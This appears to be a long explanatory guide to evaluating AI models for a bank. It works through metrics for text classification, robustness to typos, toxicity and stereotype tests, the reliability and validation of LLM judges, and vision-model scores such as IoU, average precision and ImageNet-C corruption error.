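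Anyone who wants to reproduce FMEval's scores should work from the code, because Amazon's explanations contain mistakes. AWS counts "in Antarctica" as a quasi-exact match with "Antarctica", but the clean-up would leave "in" in place because it is not an article. Schwöbel and colleagues give "the Antarctic" a precision of 1/2, although they have just explained that the metric removes "the", which would make the precision 1. They also report a ROUGE-2 of 0.67 for the autumn summary, but that is the share of single words that match. Only one of the two word pairs matches, so the score should be 0.5. These are small mistakes in toy examples, but they show how easily two tools could report different numbers under the same name. Before the bank compares F1 scores from two suppliers, it should run the same ten answers through both tools.

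### Sorting messages into classes

If the bank uses a model to sort incoming messages, FMEval finds the label in each reply before scoring it. From "The answer is 3." it extracts 3. If the correct label is 0 and the model writes "negative", FMEval finds no valid label, records "unknown" and usually marks the reply wrong. The bank can replace this step with its own code.

Accuracy is the share of messages the model labels correctly. Precision and recall work for each class as they did for the strong candidates in the hiring example. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages report fraud, and a model labels every message "not fraud". Its accuracy is 95%, but its recall for fraud is 0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class. Here recall is 0% for "fraud" and 100% for "not fraud", so balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as labeling by coin toss would get on average.

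FMEval's default settings can hide this failure because they pool all the classes before calculating precision and recall. Each mistake then counts as a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so precision and recall both equal accuracy. The useless fraud filter would score 95% on all three metrics, which a reader might mistake for three separate signs that it works. For two classes, AWS recommends changing the setting to "binary", which scores only the class of interest.

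AWS's pages also give conflicting definitions of balanced accuracy with two classes. On one page, it is the same as ordinary accuracy. On another, it is the average of recall and the true-negative rate (the share of non-fraud messages that the model labels correctly). The bank needs the second definition, which is the standard one.

Deepchecks' open-source checks for text data look for faults in the data, including the labels, which FMEval takes as given. They search for duplicate texts, identical texts with conflicting labels, items that appear in both the training and test sets, and differences between the two sets in features such as length or sentiment. They can also find groups of texts on which a classifier does unusually badly. If staff have labelled half of the "lost card" messages as "stolen card", these checks may reveal it, whereas FMEval would only report a low score.

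### Typos, capitals and stray spaces

A perturbation test alters an input in a way that should not change the right answer, such as adding the typing errors customers make on their phones, then measures how much the output changes. FMEval alters text in three ways: it replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, puts random letters in upper case, and adds or removes spaces. Bedrock also converts text to lower case and writes numbers as words, according to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*.

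For tasks with a reference answer, FMEval scores the reply to the original input (s) and the replies to P altered versions (s₁ to s_P), then averages the absolute differences, Δ = (1/P) Σ |s − sᵢ|. Suppose the assistant answers a dispute question correctly, then gets three of five misspelled versions right. The original scores 1, the misspelled versions score 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and Δ is 2/5 = 0.4.

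A model can have a low Δ and still perform badly. One that gets every question wrong, with or without typos, has a Δ of 0. In the seven-model comparison, the more accurate models tended to lose more points because they had more points to lose. Schwöbel and colleagues therefore also divided Δ by the original score, and by that measure one of the most accurate models was the most robust. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a typo that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises Δ. Some alterations change the meaning of the text, as in Amazon's own example, where the lazy dog becomes a "lazy dig".

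Open-ended replies have no reference answer, so FMEval compares the model's replies to the original and altered prompts. The word error rate is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one reply into the other, divided by the number of words in the first. "This is a cat" and "this is a dog" differ by one word in four, so their word error rate is 0.25.

Here too, the metric measures changes in wording rather than meaning. If a typo makes the model add "not" to "the drug is safe for children", the meaning is reversed but the error rate is 1/6. If the typo leads it to write "children can take the drug safely", the meaning is nearly the same but the rate is 1. Many models vary their wording from run to run, so the bank should also send the unaltered prompt several times to see how much of the change is due to the typo.

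A LatticeFlow test handles the wording problem differently. It adds synonyms and paraphrases to the typos, and a judge model checks whether each reply means the same as the reply to the original question. The score is the share of replies that do. This tolerates harmless rewording, but it still measures only consistency. An assistant that always tells customers they have 90 days to dispute a payment would get a perfect score even if the terms allow 120.

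### Toxicity scores and the classifier's own errors

To measure toxicity, FMEval passes each reply to a classifier, a second model trained to recognise abusive text. FMEval offers two classifiers. Detoxify-unbiased was trained on large collections of online comments and gives a general toxicity score from 0 to 1, plus six scores for particular kinds of abuse, such as threats and insults. ToxiGen-RoBERTa gives a single score and was trained on machine-written passages about 13 minority groups, some harmless and some subtly abusive. FMEval reports the average over all the replies.

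In the example in AWS's *Toxicity*, a model continues a news story about an armed robber with the words "Give me the money". The classifier gives this a toxicity score of about 0.001 and an even lower threat score. Those scores are sensible for a crime report, but a bank would not want its assistant to write the same words to a customer.

The classifier's mistakes become part of the tested model's score. Suppose the bank compares three models on 1,000 replies each, and the classifier gives abusive replies 0.7 on average and harmless ones 0.02. Model A writes 10 abusive replies, so its score is (10 × 0.7 + 990 × 0.02) / 1,000, or 0.027, and almost three-quarters of that comes from harmless replies. Model B writes 20 abusive replies, but its score is only 0.034. Model C writes 10, but its harmless replies often quote angry complaints, and the classifier gives those replies 0.04 on average,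 which raises the model's score to 0.047. The bank would reject model C as the most toxic, although model B wrote twice as many abusive replies.

Such errors are a known problem. Early classifiers often marked harmless mentions of minority groups as toxic, and Detoxify's training data includes a collection intended to reduce this. What a classifier was trained to detect may also differ from what testers use it to measure. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) raised this concern about Perspective, a classifier used in many language-model benchmarks, whose design may reflect a different idea of who is harmed than its use in benchmarks does. The paper also found a lack of benchmarks for harmful language in longer contexts, which matters for an assistant that holds long conversations. AWS warns that its toxicity scores may be biased or unreliable, and provides the classifiers "for convenience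 only".

The choice of prompts matters as much as the classifier. None of the seven models in Amazon's comparison wrote notably toxic answers to ordinary questions, so Schwöbel and colleagues switched to prompts that had drawn toxic text from earlier models and found large differences. The sum of the seven toxicity scores ranged from 0.07 for the best model to 1.55 for the worst. The least toxic model was not the one that did best on accuracy and robustness, so their imaginary customer had two candidates. However, the bank might reasonably give the difference in toxicity little weight, because questions about card fees are not much like sentence openings that provoke abuse. Red-teaming covers the prompts that an attacker would write for the bank's own assistant.

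Before relying on a toxicity score, the bank should have people read every high-scoring reply and a random sample of the rest. The high-scoring replies show how often the classifier flags harmless text, and the sample gives some idea of how much abuse it misses. The average score is the least useful number, since one vile reply among 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to it.

### Stereotypes in paired sentences

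FMEval's bias test uses CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs written by crowd workers in the United States. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, age and disability. AWS's *Prompt stereotyping* gives the example of "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving", paired with the same sentence with "dad" in place of "mom". FMEval computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it.

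A pair scores 1 if the more stereotypical sentence is more probable, and 0 otherwise. The stereotyping score is the average over all pairs, and AWS treats 0.5 as unbiased. A second number, log p(more stereotypical) − log p(less stereotypical), measures how strong the preference is in each pair. These probabilities are not available for many commercial models, so the bank may be unable to run the test on the models it most wants to compare.

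The score is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives "mom" a probability of 0.03 after "My" and "dad" a probability of 0.02, and gives the rest of the sentence the same probability in both cases. The sentence with "mom" is then 1.5 times as probable, and the pair counts as biased, although the difference comes only from the word after "My" and not from any association between mothers and cooking. An average of 0.5 also does not mean that a model is free of stereotypes. A model could give the stereotypical sentence a higher probability in every pair about gender and a lower probability in an equal number of pairs about race. Only the separate scores for each category would show this.

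*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reported that crowd workers had judged 80% of a sample of its sentence pairs valid, compared with 62% for a rival dataset, StereoSet, and called its own dataset "substantially more reliable". A year later, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) audited both datasets, together with WinoBias and Winogender, which test how models decide whom a pronoun refers to. It examined what each benchmark was meant to measure and whether its sentence pairs did so. It found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured, and that the pairs contained many ambiguities and unstated assumptions.

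According to a comment in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a forum thread opened by vlordier and named after the audit, 58% of the items in Winogender are sound. The project page for *CrowS-Pairs*, written by the dataset's own makers, now warns that the dataset's problems are serious enough that it "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models. FMEval still includes CrowS-Pairs, with a note that some of the pairs are low-quality or invalid.

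*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey that reanalysed all 1,508 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, still considers the dataset "a sound probe for model bias". It recommends reporting results for each category as well as overall, and treating findings about gender with caution because the metrics are themselves biased. It also warns developers against training models on the pairs, since the sentences contain the stereotypes they are meant to detect.

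Even a flawless set of pairs would measure only the probability a model assigns to certain sentences, but the bank needs to know how its assistant treats customers. Researchers comparing bias measures taken from inside models with measures of their behavior in actual tasks have often found no correlation. Given this and the disagreement Desai and colleagues found among bias benchmarks, a good CrowS-Pairs score is weak evidence that a deployed system is fair. The bank would learn more by sending its assistant the same dispute many times, changing only the customer's name, and checking whether everyone gets the same deadline, fee and offer of help.

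## Grading free text with another model

Word-overlap metrics can give a correct reply a low score because its wording differs from the reference. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, trace this to what they call the "Key Problem": the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested.

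Biderman and colleagues describe three ways to deal with the difficulty of grading free text. Testers can restrict the possible answers, for example with multiple-choice questions, but customers don't ask questions in that form. Testers can also pay experts to grade the replies, which is slow and expensive. Or they can use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge can recognise a correct reply in unfamiliar words, but it also makes mistakes, which the bank has to measure.

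### How a judge produces a score

The tester first writes a rubric, a list of what a reply must do to earn each score. The bank's rubric for disputes might require the reply to give the correct deadline, name the form to fill in and avoid promising a refund. The testing tool then sends the judge model a prompt containing the rubric, the customer's question, the assistant's reply, instructions for formatting the verdict and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict on each reply, and the tool combines the verdicts into a score.

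In a prompt printed in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) give the judge a conversation and a single criterion, and tell it to return a field named "criteria_met", set to true or false. If the criterion has several parts, the reply must meet all of them. A reply's score is the share of criteria it meets. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, also weights each criterion, and some of its criteria describe mistakes, so a model loses points for meeting them.

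Other judges give a grade. Confident AI's *G-Eval* describes a metric in which the judge turns a short criterion into a list of evaluation steps, then follows them to choose a score from 0 to 10. The tool averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and divides the result by 10. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.3 to a score of 7, 0.6 to 8 and 0.1 to 9, the weighted average is 7.8 and the final score is 0.78. Confident AI advertises that these scores vary by only 0.02 over ten or more runs, but a judge can make the same error on every run.

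A judge can also compare two replies and pick the better one. This pairwise method is useful for choosing between models, but a model can win most of its comparisons and still be too inaccurate to launch.

### Checking a reply against its source

Faithfulness, one of the most common metrics built on judges, measures how well a reply agrees with the documents the system retrieved. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for an open-source testing library, describes the method. The judge splits the reply into claims and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text, and the score is the fraction of claims that do. In the page's example, the retrieved text gives Einstein's birthplace as Germany and his birth date as 14 March 1879. The reply gives the same country but the date 20 March 1879, so the judge accepts one of its two claims and the score is 1/2.

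DeepEval, another library, computes the same ratio but has a looser rule for each claim. According to its *Faithfulness* page, a claim counts as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved text. Suppose the text gives customers 120 days to dispute a payment and doesn't mention costs or refunds. The assistant replies that customers have 120 days, that disputes are free and that refunds arrive within ten days. This reply scores 1/3 under Ragas' rule and 3/3 under DeepEval's. An optional setting, off by default, stops DeepEval from counting ambiguous claims as truthful. However, the FAQ on the same page gives the stricter rule, under which a claim missing from the text is unfaithful, so the bank should run an example like this one to find out which rule its version follows.

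DeepEval's default pass mark is also low, at 0.5, so the reply with the wrong birthday would pass. For whole conversations, DeepEval averages the scores over the assistant's turns, which can hide one very bad turn.

Even a strict faithfulness metric doesn't measure whether a reply is true. When the assistant retrieved last year's terms and told customers they had 90 days, its replies were fully faithful to those terms but false. The bank found the error by comparing the replies with a reference answer from the current terms.

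### What judges get wrong

A judge model may give different verdicts on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judges the same pairs of replies repeatedly, on 29 tasks. The verdict changed between runs 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time for 28% of the questions.

Judges that compare two replies may also favour the reply in one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They showed each pair of replies in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the first position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, because it kept favouring the same position. Norman and colleagues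 switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might do better with it on.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger position bias in judges from four older families of open models. When the order of the replies was swapped, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. A judge guessing at random would pick a different winner in about 50%, so these judges were often following the position instead of the content.

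The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a reply's extra length and its chance of winning, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired replies with expanded versions of themselves and found that the preference depended on the judge. Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer version (scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is neutral), a Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Padding may matter more than ordinary differences in length. The bank can easily test its judge for this effect by adding a few empty sentences to replies the judge has already graded.

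A judge may also give better marks to models from its own family. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often picks its own family may simply belong to a good one. To separate the two, Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate the same and changed the judge. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, since the effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

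Pombal and colleagues looked for the same bias in twelve judges, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models, using yes/no criteria that software could verify. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, as 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were correct. The bias had a clearer effect on HealthBench, where GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. HealthBench has no answer key, so these figures are relative to a majority vote of five judges. The two Llama judges did not favour themselves on HealthBench. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in judges that grade text about images. If the bank is choosing between models from two companies, it should use a judge from a third company.

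A judge model's grades can depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of each prompt. For example, one version asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Agreement beyond chance was 0.89 out of 1 when the researchers repeated one prompt unchanged, but averaged 0.40 across wordings. Human graders given the same wordings reached 0.80. The judge models were most consistent when checking whether an answer was grounded in evidence (0.69) and much less consistent when grading open-ended replies (0.28). Some of the wordings may differ in meaning, since people rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100.

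In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. They gave 25 judges each item in two wordings, repeated each wording, and subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts from the disagreement between wordings. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the effect exceeded their threshold for practical importance on only two. Agreement fell most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The bank will probably get more consistent verdicts by asking whether a reply gives the 120-day deadline than by asking for a mark out of five.

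The rubric may even have little effect on a judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, so that a correct judge would always reverse its verdict. The judge did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of LLaMA's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some criteria may still have been faulty, but most would have to be faulty to explain the result. The bank could copy this test with twenty replies and a rubric that requires the wrong deadline.

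### Validating the judge against people

These figures apply to particular judges and prompts, so the bank has to validate its own judge and prompt. It can draw a random sample of replies, have dispute specialists grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compare the specialists' grades with those verdicts.

Suppose the specialists pass 180 of 200 replies and fail 20. The judge also passes 180 and fails 20, but only 10 of the replies it fails are ones the specialists also failed. The two agree on 170 passes and 10 failures, or 90% of the sample. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the specialists just as often.

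Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders gave verdicts at random while keeping their pass rates. Here p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Subasic and colleagues cite 0.61 as a generally accepted minimum.

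Kappa and percentage agreement are comparable only if they cover the same items. On MT-Bench, a set of chat replies compared by experts, Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally likely verdicts (first, second or tie), 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Their percentage leaves out the pairs that experts called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, so judges differ far more on some tasks than on others.

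Experts also disagree with one another. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues kept agreed on 66.5% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. If the bank's own specialists agree no better than that, the bank needs a clearer rubric before it can attribute their disagreements with the judge model to the model's errors.

Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. For a test that looks for bad replies, sensitivity (or recall) is the share of bad replies that the judge rejects, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. The bank's judge rejects 10 of the 20 bad replies, a sensitivity of 50%, and passes 170 of the 180 good ones, a specificity of 94%. Missing half the bad replies would be a serious fault if the bank used the judge to decide which replies a person should check.

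Norman and colleagues recommend showing pairwise judges every pair in both orders and repeating the test at least three times. Testers often count a pair as a tie if the winner changes with the order. This cancels the position bias but also discards any information the verdicts gave about those pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order made three judges significantly less accurate on deliberately misleading pairs, including a drop of 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o.

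Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel that represented all four families equally. Testers can also combine verdicts from several wordings of the prompt. Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the benefit of using all five wordings at about twice the cost of using one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's, so that someone can later check individual verdicts.

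### When failures are rare

A judge that classifies most replies correctly can still give a misleading count of failures. Suppose 1% of the assistant's replies are unsafe, and the judge catches 80% of unsafe replies but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Among 10,000 replies, the judge flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 80 of these 278 flags, about 29%, are correct, and the share of replies flagged is 2.8%, nearly three times the true failure rate.

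The bank can work backwards from the observed rate. If θ is the true failure rate, the judge flags a share p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate (the sensitivity, here 0.80) and FPR is the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity, here 0.02). Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the failure-rate version used here.

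The formula recovers the exact answer because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, the bank has to estimate those rates from replies that people have labelled, and small errors in the estimates matter a lot when failures are rare. If specialists label 500 safe replies, the judge should wrongly flag about 10 of them, but 7 or 13 would not be surprising. If it flagged 7, the bank would estimate a false positive rate of 1.4% and a failure rate of 1.8%. If it flagged 13, the estimates would be 2.6% and 0.2%.

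When failures are rare, having people read all 278 flagged replies is safer. They would confirm 80 as unsafe, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives the correct total of 100. The bank then needs to estimate only the sensitivity, but a random sample of 200 replies would contain about two unsafe ones, which is far too few. The specialists would need to collect or write more unsafe examples, similar to those the assistant produces.

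For more common failures, the bank can use prediction-powered inference, which combines many verdicts from a judge with a smaller number of human ones. Suppose specialists grade a random sample of 200 replies and pass 85%. The judge passes 91% of the same sample but only 90% of the 10,000 replies that the specialists haven't graded. The sample therefore seems slightly better than the rest, so the bank lowers the specialists' figure by one point, to 84%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a refined version called PPI++, which multiplies this adjustment by a weight. The weight shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate then depends almost entirely on the human grades. By Fiedler's account, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ needs fewer human labels than the Rogan–Gladen formula for the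 same precision.

### When the judge treats two models differently

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so measuring them once and reusing them for every model can make comparisons less accurate. Suppose models A and B both give unsafe replies 1% of the time. The judge wrongly flags 2% of A's safe replies but 4% of B's, because B often quotes angry customers. In total, it flags 2.8% of A's replies and 4.8% of B's. If the bank corrects both results with the error rates it measured on A, it gets the right answer for A, 1%, but 3.5% for B. This increases the false difference between the models from 2 percentage points to 2.5.

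Fiedler found a more extreme case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, far from the true difference. PPI++, with human-style labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

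Fiedler recommends Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as a simple warning sign. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. In the biology case, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The bank should therefore label a sample of answers from each model, report J separately for both, and avoid naming a winner if either value is close to zero. Similar J values do not guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models accurately. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

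## Testing vision models: accuracy, object detection, corrupted images and subgroups

The bank's payslip reader is easier to score than its assistant, because each payslip shows one net pay figure, which the model either copies correctly or doesn't. Software can do almost all the marking without a judge model. Choosing the test photographs is harder, because customers take them in dim kitchens and at odd angles, and sometimes photograph the wrong document.

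### Sorting images into classes

Before it reads anything, the system has to recognise what the customer has uploaded. A confusion matrix counts how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 uploads:

| True class | Model answers "payslip" | Model answers "bank statement" | Model answers "tax form" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip (800) | 780 | 15 | 5 |
| Bank statement (150) | 12 | 135 | 3 |
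| Tax form (50) | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 940, so accuracy is 94%. The bottom row gives the recall for tax forms, 25/50 or 50%, and the last column gives their precision, 25/33 or 76%. The matrix shows that the model mistakes most of the missed tax forms for payslips, so the system will look for a monthly net pay on a form that contains yearly figures. It doesn't show how confident the model was, how serious each mistake is or what the misread photographs have in common.

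### Finding objects in an image

Next, the system draws a box around the net pay and passes the contents to a text reader. The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and reference boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference box is 120 pixels wide and 40 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. They share 100 × 30 = 3,000 pixels and cover 4,800 + 4,800 − 3,000 = 6,600, so the IoU is 0.45. A common rule accepts a box if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one fails.

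IoU does not account for the content that a predicted box misses. If the box cuts off only the left 24 pixels of an amount 120 pixels wide, its IoU is 96/120, or 0.80. But those pixels may contain the first digit of 2,450, in which case the bank records a net pay of 450. A box that contains the whole amount plus 30 blank pixels on each side has an IoU of 120/180, or 0.67. A threshold of 0.75 would pass the first box and fail the second, so the bank should also check the final amount by exact match.

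For images with many objects, such as street scenes, testers use average precision (AP). A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence, and the tester sorts the boxes for one class from most to least confident. A box is correct if it overlaps enough with an object that no earlier box has matched, so a second box around the same pedestrian is an error. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians, and the detector's five sorted boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, is 1/1 at the first pedestrian found, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which counts as 0. AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

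Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision (AP) for each class. If AP is 0.93 for cars, 0.90 for traffic signs and 0.69 for pedestrians, mAP is 0.84, which hides the weak result for pedestrians. COCO, a widely used detection benchmark, also averages over ten intersection-over-union (IoU) thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a COCO score is not comparable with an mAP computed only at 0.5.

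AP would be 0.69 whether the missed pedestrian was 80 metres away or five metres in front of the car. COCO's separate scores for small, medium and large objects help a little because distant people look small, but a nearby child half hidden by a parked car also looks small. AP also summarises performance across all confidence cutoffs, whereas a car uses one. Someone approving the detector needs its recall at that cutoff, broken down by distance.

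### Checking the model's confidence

The bank wants to send doubtful readings to its staff, so it needs to know whether the model's confidence is reliable. AP doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and would stay the same if the model halved them all. Expected calibration error, which COMPL-AI uses for language models, compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose the payslip reader is 98% confident on average about 800 readings and gets 97% of them right, but is 90% confident on average about another 200 and gets 70% right. The error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048, and most of it comes from the smaller group.

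A low calibration error doesn't mean the model's confidence is useful. A model that is 94% confident about every reading and right 94% of the time has an error of 0, but the bank can't tell which readings to check. Opposite mistakes can also cancel out. If the model is too confident about night photographs and not confident enough about daytime ones, a confidence band that contains both may look perfectly calibrated.

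### When a good average hides a bad subgroup

Overall accuracy can hide the same kind of problem. Suppose the payslip reader gets 97% of 10,000 photographs right, but only 60% of the 200 that customers took at night. Its accuracy on the other photographs is (9,700 − 120) / 9,800, or 97.8%, so the night photographs lower the overall figure by less than a percentage point, even though they account for 80 of the 300 errors. If the model misread every night photograph, its overall accuracy would still be 95.8%, enough to pass a test with a 95% threshold.

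The remedy is to score each important slice (a subset of items that share a feature) separately, with its own threshold. This takes planning because a random sample of 500 photographs would include only about ten taken at night. One way to get more items for a slice is to make degraded copies of existing ones. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from business documents, includes 38 documents in both a clean and a degraded version with the same expected values, so any difference in score comes from the image quality. It leaves out creases and curved pages because the exact movement of each word could not be calculated. A bank that receives crumpled payslips would need to photograph some for its own tests.

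Developers can only score a model on the subgroups they have thought of and labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, describes a well-known case in which developers missed one. The model looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the model did much better on them than on untreated patients. A hospital most needs the model to find the untreated patients, but the dataset had a single label for both groups.

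*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites other research in which chest X-ray classifiers were brittle even when nobody had recognised a confounding factor, so relying on a list of known slices is risky. The bank's engineers should also look through the misread photographs for shared features, such as one employer's layout or one model of phone, then collect new photographs with those features to check whether the pattern is real.

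### Corrupted images

Testers can also damage good images on purpose. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard method. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. The types are grouped into noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, so every image has 75 damaged versions.

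Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. For each corruption type, they add up the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE). Relative mCE first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, so it measures how much error the corruptions add.

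Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank two models differently. Suppose the bank uses its old payslip reader as the baseline. On clean photographs, the old reader misreads 40% and the new one 10%. As blur increases, the old reader's error rates are 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65%, and the new one's are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The new reader's corruption error is 200/275, or 73%, so it makes fewer mistakes on blurred photographs. Its relative corruption error is (200 − 50) / (275 − 200), or 200%, so blur reduces its accuracy twice as much as the old reader's. The bank should prefer the new reader, but has a reason to ask customers to retake blurred photographs.

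Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in the networks of the time. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but most of the progress came from better accuracy on clean images, and relative robustness had hardly changed. The average also hid wide differences between corruptions, from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels to imitate frosted glass. Averaging over severities hides differences too, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of models on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption can change with its strength.

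The benchmark's rules discourage training on the test corruptions, because a network can learn to handle one kind of blur without coping better with others. This rule is hard to follow with models trained on huge collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in one such collection, and recent models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. A good score may therefore reflect familiarity with blur more than an ability to handle unexpected damage. *LAION-C* introduces six deliberately strange distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, and tests 58 vision models on them. Scores varied far more between models than on older benchmarks, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

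Familiarity is less of a problem for the bank, which cares about ordinary blur and wants the model to have seen plenty of it. The bank's problem is that mCE gives snow as much weight as defocus. Testers can keep the method and change the list of corruptions, as *uTHCD-C* (2026) did for handwritten Tamil characters by including one that thins the pen strokes. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) has a list better suited to payslips. Its 15 operations imitate faults in printing, paper, photography and digital processing, including ink bleed, folds, uneven light and a page tilted by up to four degrees.

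### Small changes designed to fool the model

ImageNet-C measures average performance under damage that doesn't depend on the model being tested. An adversarial perturbation test instead searches for the most harmful small change to each image. For an image x with the right answer y, the software looks for a change δ, within a fixed limit, that makes the model's answer to x + δ differ from y. The limit is often on how far any colour value may move. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and Taori and colleagues used limits of 2 steps and half a step. Changes that small are very hard to see. The score is the share of images that the model still gets right.

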